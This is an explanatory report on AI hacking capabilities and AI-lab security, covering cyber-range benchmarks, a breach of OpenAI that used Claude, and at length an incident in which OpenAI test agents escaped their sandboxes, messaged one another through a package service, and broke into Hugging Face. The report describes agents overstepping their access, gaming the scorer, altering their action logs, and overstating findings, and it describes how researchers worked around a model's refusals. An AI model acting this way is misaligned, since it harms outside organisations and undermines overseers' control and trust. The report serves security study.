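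The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its gain in finding them was unclear. It attributed much of the practical benefit to fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

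ExploitGym also gives some indirect evidence of how well models find flaws. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 157 of them. It captured the other 69 through a different flaw, often a more useful one in nearby code. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags this way. Some of these may have been old flaws that the models recalled, and the assigned flaw gave them a clue about where to look. Still, in a few cases the models abandoned the assigned flaw and searched for an entirely new way in.

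### Taking over a simulated company

A cyber range is a practice computer network on which someone can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and in most of the published results it could use up to 100 million tokens.

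| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (China, open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Secondhand accounts give various scores for Opus 4.6. The 16 steps are AISI's own average at the full token budget. A score means little without its token budget, because models get further when they can use more tokens.

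A small gain in reliability at each step can double how often a model completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete the attack 3 times in 10, and at 98.4% to complete it 6 times in 10. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. A later version of Mythos Preview, with the same model name, went from 3 takeovers in 10 attempts to 6. It was also the first model to finish AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

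An attempt by an AI model is cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 per run but didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. If a human attacker did the work, 20 hours of expert time would be a large part of the cost of an operation this size.

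The range is easier to attack than a real network because AISI deliberately built a route through it, no security staff are watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access.

### A network with no planted route

The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, removes one of those advantages. Its designers worked through the likely threats, put the network through a security review and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range tests whether a model can find a route that the designers missed.

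OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in response that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

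Fifty dollars is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, although an amateur would not have this model with its safeguards off. The evidence is limited because a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and nobody was defending the network. Twelve successes on one network also show that the model reliably finds that network's weak point, but not how many other well-designed networks have one. Even so, later OpenAI models routinely passed a test that an earlier one had failed completely, so it is risky for a lab to rely on a score from even six months ago.

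Anthropic's results point the same way, though they compare only its own models. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the security tests Anthropic reported, including ExploitGym. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every security test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, which is reassuring, but an intruder can do a great deal with familiar methods of attack.

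### What defenses do to the scores

To measure the effect of ordinary technical defenses, Wang and colleagues took every task that a model had solved and ran it again with standard protections turned on. One such protection places programs at random locations in memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where anything is.

| Model | Exploits with defenses off | Exploits with defenses on | Share that survived |
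|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| The four other models together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The defenses stopped most of the exploits, but a smaller share of those from stronger models. GPT-5.5 succeeded a little more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 with the defenses off, and seven times as often with them on. If this continues, protections that work well against today's open-weight models will be much less effective against the next frontier model. In the meantime, they still raise the attacker's costs. If GPT-5.5's attempts had cost the same $31,000 but produced only 21 exploits, each exploit would have cost nearly $1,500 rather than $259.

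Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench keeps such protections on throughout. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, and Epoch notes that its developers chose flaws they knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code. In the joint British and American test in July, the strongest models managed to run code using 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did not manage it with any.

Testers have much less data on monitoring, a different kind of defense that works by catching the attacker. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* builds its scenarios from real incidents and includes defensive monitoring. According to Epoch, Mythos 5 completed 37% of the benchmark's attacks from end to end, Mythos Preview 29%, Claude Opus 4.8 17% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro none. These results are well below the best scores on The Last Ones, but the scenarios also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show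 how much the monitoring contributed.

Few tests so far have pitted models against a security team that is actively trying to catch them. AISI says it is adding active defenses to its ranges, and Sperisen and colleagues call for such tests but warn that they are expensive and depend on how good the defenders are. Active defenders could greatly reduce success rates. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and each step carries an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. Only 19% of attempts would avoid every alarm, and the success rate would fall to about 12%. It would fall to 2% if the chance of an alarm were 10% per step, and to 43% if it were 1%.

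So critics are right that the ranges exaggerate the threat, but how much depends on a number that nobody has published for an AI lab. The 5% in the example also assumes that somebody acts on the alarm in time, but a five-hour attack can start after the staff have gone home and finish before they come back. A model could also learn to be quieter if its testers or trainers penalized it for setting off alarms, which AISI's ranges have not done.

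### What a skilled team could add

The tests also leave out things that would help an attacker. ExploitGym allows one attempt per task, gives the model no specialized tools and stops after two hours. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept producing new exploits without a clear plateau. Different models also solved different tasks. Counting the longer runs, the models together solved 239, about 50% more than the best single model solved in two hours. An attacker who used several models and gave them more time would get closer to that total.

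Even a mediocre model is useful to an attacker who can keep retrying. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate, 10 independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one takeover. Failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders, so retrying helps most against unmonitored targets.

How well a model attacks a network also depends on the software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, try to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end unaided. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that organizes the model's work and supplies it with tools, and that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. This was one firm's test on one network, but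 if the result holds up, a ranking of models tested without a harness is a poor guide to what a well-equipped group could do with a model that anyone can download.

None of these experiments compared expert hackers using a frontier model with experts working alone. RAND's study of human users came closest, but its participants were novices and fairly technical people, and the chatbots they used are now old. For an AI lab, this may be the most important gap in the evidence, because the attackers it worries about most are state-backed teams. These teams could finish a partly working exploit that would count as a failure on a benchmark, and could handle the steps where the model gets stuck.

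### From a test network to a lab

An AI lab is a much larger target than The Last Ones, and it has people whose job is to notice intruders. The ranges also end when the model controls the network. Someone stealing weights would still have to get past the two-person approval rule and move terabytes through a narrow connection, and no published test covers those steps.

The earlier stages probably carry over better. For two weeks, engineers at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for security flaws in a test copy of the institute's cloud research platform. Security professionals had built the platform and it was defended, but the engineers still found several real problems, including a setting that let an attacker impersonate other users. The engineers knew the system better than an outsider would, but any company using cloud services could make the same kind of mistake.

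Models have also broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes unauthorized access by Claude models to three other organizations. OpenAI has since tested whether GPT-6 Astra leaves a decoy system alone when an ExploitGym problem gets hard (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

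A lab should therefore assume that an attacker with an unrestricted frontier model can move through the ordinary parts of its network quickly and cheaply unless someone notices. There is much less evidence that such an attacker could get past the controls around the model weights, mainly because nobody has published a test of those controls.

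## Have attackers used AI against AI developers?

In the clearest public case, three security researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI in July 2026, then told OpenAI how they did it. Criminals and government spies also use AI in their attacks, but the best-known accounts of their campaigns don't name an AI lab as a victim.

### A break-in at OpenAI

In September 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security firm, published *Hacking OpenAI* under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. It describes how they took control of OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, through a flaw in one of that software's components. A weakness in OpenAI's own login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had signed in to the forum. Through one of those accounts, they could use Codex,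 OpenAI's coding assistant, which the employee had connected to the company's internal code repository.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | The researchers start examining the forum's software |
| July 25, 05:00 to 06:00 | They control the forum |
| 08:00 to 10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 13:30 to 15:30 | They get into employee accounts and the code repository, then stop |
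| 22:50 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

The team went from the forum to OpenAI's code in about nine hours. Nothing in their timeline suggests that OpenAI noticed the intrusion before the team reported it. The route to the code stayed open for hours after the report. That would have been long enough to steal the code, because code files are small. Copying 10 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 13 minutes.

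The researchers wanted to prove their access without learning any secrets, so they used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to a file in the repository. They did not claim to have reached any model weights, and they did not show that they could have sabotaged OpenAI's software, since a proposed change normally has to pass a review before it takes effect. But they could have read the code, and possibly email and Slack messages, since employees can connect those services to their accounts. The team took over people's accounts and did not attack the model itself, though some coverage suggested otherwise. For example, CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) describes a hack of "OpenAI's ChatGPT tool".

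Three people carried out the operation in three days. That is nine person-days, less than RAND's scale allows a "professional opportunist", the attacker that an SL2 lab should stop. The figure slightly understates what the attack required, because the team was highly skilled and had begun studying AI companies a few months earlier. The comparison doesn't contradict the reported ratings that put OpenAI at or just below SL3, since those ratings concern the theft of weights, but it suggests that OpenAI protected its code much less well than RAND's scale would require for its weights.

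### How much difference one model upgrade made

The team used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw in the forum's software. The developers of the affected component had changed the faulty code the year before, but they had not labeled the change as a security fix, and it never reached the version the forum was running.

Opus 4.8 then got stuck trying to turn the flaw into a working exploit. According to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, it could write an exploit that worked with a standard protection switched off. Over several sessions, it failed to write one that worked reliably against the forum's real setup. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the researchers gave it the same problem in a new session. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in about three hours. The researchers adapted it to the type of computer the forum used and had broken in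 by the next morning. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, also credits the new model with the breakthrough.

This could have been luck, since a model that fails at a task several times may succeed on the next try. If "several" means four sessions, and both models had the same chance of success in each one, the probability of four failures followed by a success is at most about 8%, whatever that chance was. So luck is possible but not the most likely explanation. The researchers may also have learned from the failed sessions and set the problem up better for Opus 5, which is harder to rule out. Still, the result fits the pattern in ExploitGym, where stronger models kept more of their successes once the testers turned on standard protections.

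If the upgrade did make the difference, a failed attack shouldn't reassure a lab much, because an attacker can keep a list of flaws that today's models can't exploit and retry them all the day a new model comes out. In this case the wait was about a day. The lab's best response is to fix the flaws that its own models can find but not yet exploit, even though such flaws look like a low priority.

Trent objects to the idea that Claude hacked OpenAI. People chose the target, guessed that the forum might lead to something more valuable, built a test copy of it and found the weakness in OpenAI's login system. They also decided when to stop. Claude refused to write exploits against live systems, and the researchers had to work around this. Trent is right that the attack was far from autonomous, but he also points out that writing this kind of exploit used to take a specialist weeks, so the model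 removed what might have been the slowest step. Opus 5 was a newly released commercial model, and its refusals did not stop skilled users with a plausible story from getting what they needed.

The team then looked for the same weak component in the products of other large companies, including Slack and Meta. Trent puts the cost of that wider campaign at under $3,000 in model usage. Hacktron said that only Shopify noticed, even though the researchers sent thousands of malformed files and crashed the programs that processed them. This is only a rough indication of how often real companies notice AI-assisted attacks, because probing for a flaw produces fewer signs of an attack than moving through a network. The tests on simulated networks could not measure this at all.

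### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI fixed its login weakness about 14 hours after the first report. On September 1 it paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The company stressed that the payment was only for the login weakness, because the program explicitly excluded testing of the forum.

Such an exclusion makes sense because OpenAI does not own the forum's software and can't easily give strangers permission to attack it. But the exclusion would not have stopped a criminal, and researchers who followed the rules could not have tested the route that led to OpenAI's code.

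OpenAI has since moved to close that gap. On November 6 it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defenses.

The company also raised its top bounty to $172,000, as Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, although OpenAI reserves it for exceptional critical findings. Trent complains that $6,500 was tiny compared with what the access would have been worth to a thief. A bounty has to make the work worthwhile, but it doesn't have to match a spy agency's offer, because most researchers would never sell to one. For nine person-days,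 $6,500 comes to about $720 a day, which is reasonable pay for a team that succeeds at once, but the same bounty would be poor pay for months of looking.

### What hostile groups have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organizations, starting in mid-September. The targets included major technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic said the group got into only a small number of them.

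The hackers built a system that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing stolen passwords, and passed the jobs to Claude. The system tracked the overall attack and controlled when it moved to the next phase. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* describes outside researchers' doubts about the higher figure. Anthropic itself gave some grounds for doubt, saying that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. In Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, an Anthropic employee explains that Claude might report that it had got into a system when it hadn't, so people had to check its work.

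Having to check the AI's work can greatly reduce how much an attacker gains. Suppose a campaign used to take 1,000 hours of human work and AI takes over 90% of it. The same staff can now run ten campaigns instead of one. If they also have to spend 100 hours per campaign checking false claims, they can run only five. That is still a large increase, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones this group used. The critics are probably right that "90% autonomous" makes the attack sound more independent than it was, but a state could gain a lot from AI that needs regular supervision.

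A lone criminal can work in a similar way. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who had taken over someone's server and was using it to launch further attacks. The server's owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning up the machine. The files showed that Claude Code carried out most of the attacks, with some help from Codex. The attacker had used AI to develop exploits for publicly known flaws, and had looked into making money by stealing bitcoin and selling access to hacked networks.

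These logs are useful because they don't depend on an AI company's account of its own customers. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its service, but not what they do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. However, the logs are biased toward careless attackers, since they survive only because the attacker left them on a machine that someone else controlled. A state-backed team would probably make fewer such mistakes.

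Neither case shows an attack on an AI lab. Anthropic did not name the technology firms on the 2025 target list, and the criminal seems to have wanted money rather than models. But a group that can use AI to spy on a bank or a chemical company can use the same system against a lab, which runs many of the same kinds of software. In some break-ins at labs, the intruders were models under test rather than outside attackers, as in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

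### Copying a model by asking it questions

Labs have reported many more attempts to copy their models by distillation (training a rival model on the original model's answers). In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team described one campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini models. The senders were trying to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the campaign as it happened and reduced what the senders could learn.

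A current model may write thousands of words of working on a hard mathematics problem before it gives a final number. A rival model trained on the number alone learns very little, but one trained on the working can learn how to approach similar problems. To make this kind of copying harder, labs often hide the full reasoning and show users a summary.

Google's example is much smaller than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic blamed on three Chinese labs. Those exchanges averaged about 670 per fraudulent account, few enough that many accounts could have passed for ordinary heavy users. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

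A lab has to defend against distillation and weight theft differently. It receives every query from someone distilling its model, so it can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and make its answers less useful for training. The distiller also has to start again when a better model appears. Someone who steals weights needs to break in only once, and closing accounts afterwards makes no difference.

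The difference also affects which attacks outsiders hear about. Labs can count distillation attempts from their own records, which is partly why their reports give precise figures. They have no comparable record of spies who got in undetected. Google said in the same February report that it had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only what Google could observe, and much has changed since February.

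### Known espionage against labs

The best-known outside breach of a lab happened before AI models could have helped the attacker much. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

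The public learned of the breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because people told a newspaper about it.

In the clearest espionage case, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2023, he had copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run AI models, while building ties to companies in China. He had legitimate access to the information, so he did not need to hack anything. In RAND's terms, what he stole is closer to algorithmic insights than to model weights.

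SecurityWeek reports that outside attackers also compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and took credential material from the company's code repositories. To be safe, OpenAI would have to replace every stolen password and key before an intruder could use it.

Labs evidently expect governments to target them. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board and to the committee that oversees its safety and security. The appointment suggests that OpenAI is worried about such attacks, and perhaps that it wants customers and officials to see that it is, but it isn't evidence that anyone has broken in.

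### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

No lab or government has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights. The nearest confirmed cases are leaks by people who had permission to use the models. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither company had protected the weights with the kind of defenses that labs now describe.

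The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because a theft might not become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice. A thief has good reason to stay quiet, since a lab that learns of the theft can close the route and warn others. A lab that does find out may say nothing to protect its reputation, or because the government asks it to stay silent during an investigation. OpenAI's handling of the 2023 breach shows that a lab may keep even a fairly minor incident to itself.

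The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model should change estimates only a little if such thefts usually stay secret. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that a theft has already happened. If they think there is a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it, the lack of reports should lower their estimate to about 17%. If they think there is an 80% chance, their estimate should fall to about 5%. These starting figures are invented, and people disagree mainly about how likely a theft would be to become public.

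The lack of reports is probably slightly stronger evidence that weights haven't been stolen than that other secrets haven't, because a lab is more likely to notice terabytes leaving its network than a few pages of notes. So it would be less surprising to learn that spies have been collecting research ideas for years than that they have several complete models.

There would be no public reports of stolen weights if nobody had stolen any, so some people are wrong to treat the lack of reports as a sign that something is being hidden. Better evidence of theft would be a stolen file found on someone else's computers, or documents from a defector. A foreign model that behaved very much like Claude or GPT would not settle the matter, because its makers could have produced the resemblance by distillation.

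## What happened when AI agents broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An agent is a model that can run commands and keep working on a task without a person directing each step. Nobody told these agents to attack either company. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests whether a model can write working exploits, and they left the test environment to look for a way to pass. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team of outside researchers have published accounts of the incident.

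### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service. On May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet anyway and failed.

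Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and left their own, so the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. On May 26, some of them gained unintended internet access for the first time.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package service, and late on July 4 their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that security staff opened an incident the next day, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, Axios reports, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and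 set up a new message board the same day.

The repair fixed particular flaws but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. It found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as the run went on. Some of this probing had helped the model complete tasks, so training had rewarded the behavior.

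### The attack on Hugging Face

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards, as testers usually do when they measure hacking skill.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the benchmark's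 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed days earlier without attacking anyone.

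On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset. Early on Saturday, July 11, agents used a zero-day to get secrets out of one of Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon they could run their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers that work together. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform, and they copied four private code repositories.

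The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily breakdown, with 7,677 actions on July 11 alone, or one every 11 seconds. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Failures barely slowed the agents, since they could try another path at once.

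### How long the agents kept their access

Readers can use the published times to calculate how long the agents had each kind of access before one of the companies began to shut it off.

| What the agents gained | When (UTC) | When a company began to shut it off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access | May 26, 18:24 | July 5, OpenAI | 40 days |
| Administrator access to the package service | June 26, 20:15 | July 5, OpenAI | 9 days |
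| Internet access after the rebuild | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, OpenAI | 12 days |
| Secrets from a Hugging Face server | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, Hugging Face | 2 days |
| Administrator access to the package service again | July 13, 08:46 | July 19, OpenAI | 6 days |
| Secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems | July 19, 14:43 | July 19, OpenAI | 3 hours |

During most of the 40 days in the first row, somebody at OpenAI knew something was wrong. In late May, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, less than a day after agents became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

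OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. At least two groups of employees had seen the board, but what they knew did not reach those leaders, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem.

The on-call staff's advice is easier to understand given that ExploitGym has models attack software, so odd network activity from a run can look like a normal part of the test. This is a risk for any lab that runs hacking tests, because a human intruder in the same environment could hide among the test traffic. Staff might trace the activity to the test, as they did in June, and stop investigating.

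On Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03, before the worst of the damage to OpenAI. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster. These agents ran on another unreleased model and had got into the package service using stolen material that the earlier agents had left there. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and its accounts describe no theft of model weights.

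OpenAI had still not connected any of this to Hugging Face, which on July 16 had disclosed an intrusion by unknown AI agents. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, had asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It contacted Hugging Face again on July 20 because its own investigation had found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible. This was nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face and a week after they lost access. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

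Hugging Face did not name an attacker when it announced the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the attacker was using, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one. Hugging Face's investigation did turn up a clue, the address of OpenAI's package service, which it reported to OpenAI on July 20. For five days after the disclosure, the public could not tell whether the break-in was an accident at a lab or a deliberate attack by criminals or a government.

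### How Hugging Face used AI to respond

Large online services produce far more security alerts than their staff can read. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate signs of a real attack from everyday noise in its alerts. The company says this system flagged the intrusion by connecting several related signals.

Hugging Face's detection system did not work quickly enough to prevent serious damage. According to noze, several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nothing connected those signs or raised their priority while it was under way. The intruders were inside for a whole weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the delay came at least partly from how the company handled warnings.

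AI seems to have helped more with the investigation that followed. Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done, which credentials they had taken and which of their actions had any effect. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to analyze the full log, and it says they did in hours what would usually take days.

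After an attack, a company has to replace every credential the intruder copied, so its safety depends on finding them all. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and decoding the traffic found four times as many. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it might have left many stolen credentials working.

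Hours instead of days is Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody ran the same investigation without AI for comparison. AI analysis also makes mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read about 1,300 very long records. They estimate that their investigation, including some experiments, used about $400,000 of free API credits. Hugging Face could check the reconstruction against its platform's logs, which should have caught some errors, though perhaps not a credential that the analysis had missed.

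### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face first tried to do the forensic work with hosted American models, but their safeguards interfered. A defender investigating an attack has to give the model many real attack commands and ask what they do, and an attacker might make a very similar request. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work, according to Forlini.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems. GLM 5.2 is well behind the best American models at attacking networks, but it was good enough to help explain an attack by much stronger models, probably because reading a record of an attack is easier than finding a way in.

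Hugging Face was lucky to have the hardware and expertise for this, since a smaller company in the middle of an attack might have neither. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their chosen model on real malicious material before they need it, and to keep one they can run locally.

This problem is a smaller risk for frontier labs, because they can run their own models without the filters that customers face. After the incident, OpenAI used its models to search its critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. The refusals affect everyone else, including the small software companies that labs depend on.

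The refusals had some justification, though, because a provider that sees only a stranger's request cannot reliably tell an investigator from a criminal who wants help repairing a broken exploit. If it relaxed its filters for anyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, criminals would make the same claim. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets approved defenders use its models more fully for security work. It also encouraged other defenders to apply. Checking who the customer is makes more sense than guessing intent from a log file, but the company has to apply before it needs the help. Hugging Face had already finished its most urgent work when it joined the program. Attackers would also have a reason to steal an approved account, since they would face fewer refusals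 when using it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the attack, encrypted their weights, removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran, and paused some training. Risky test jobs must now run inside stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network restrictions, so one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building tools that use its own models to attack these defenses regularly.

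Before the attack, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. In this kind of monitoring, an AI system reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI had not switched the monitors on for the tests that led to the attack. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

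OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have put the warning around July 10, about nine days earlier than the real one. The estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. The agents also experimented with altering the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

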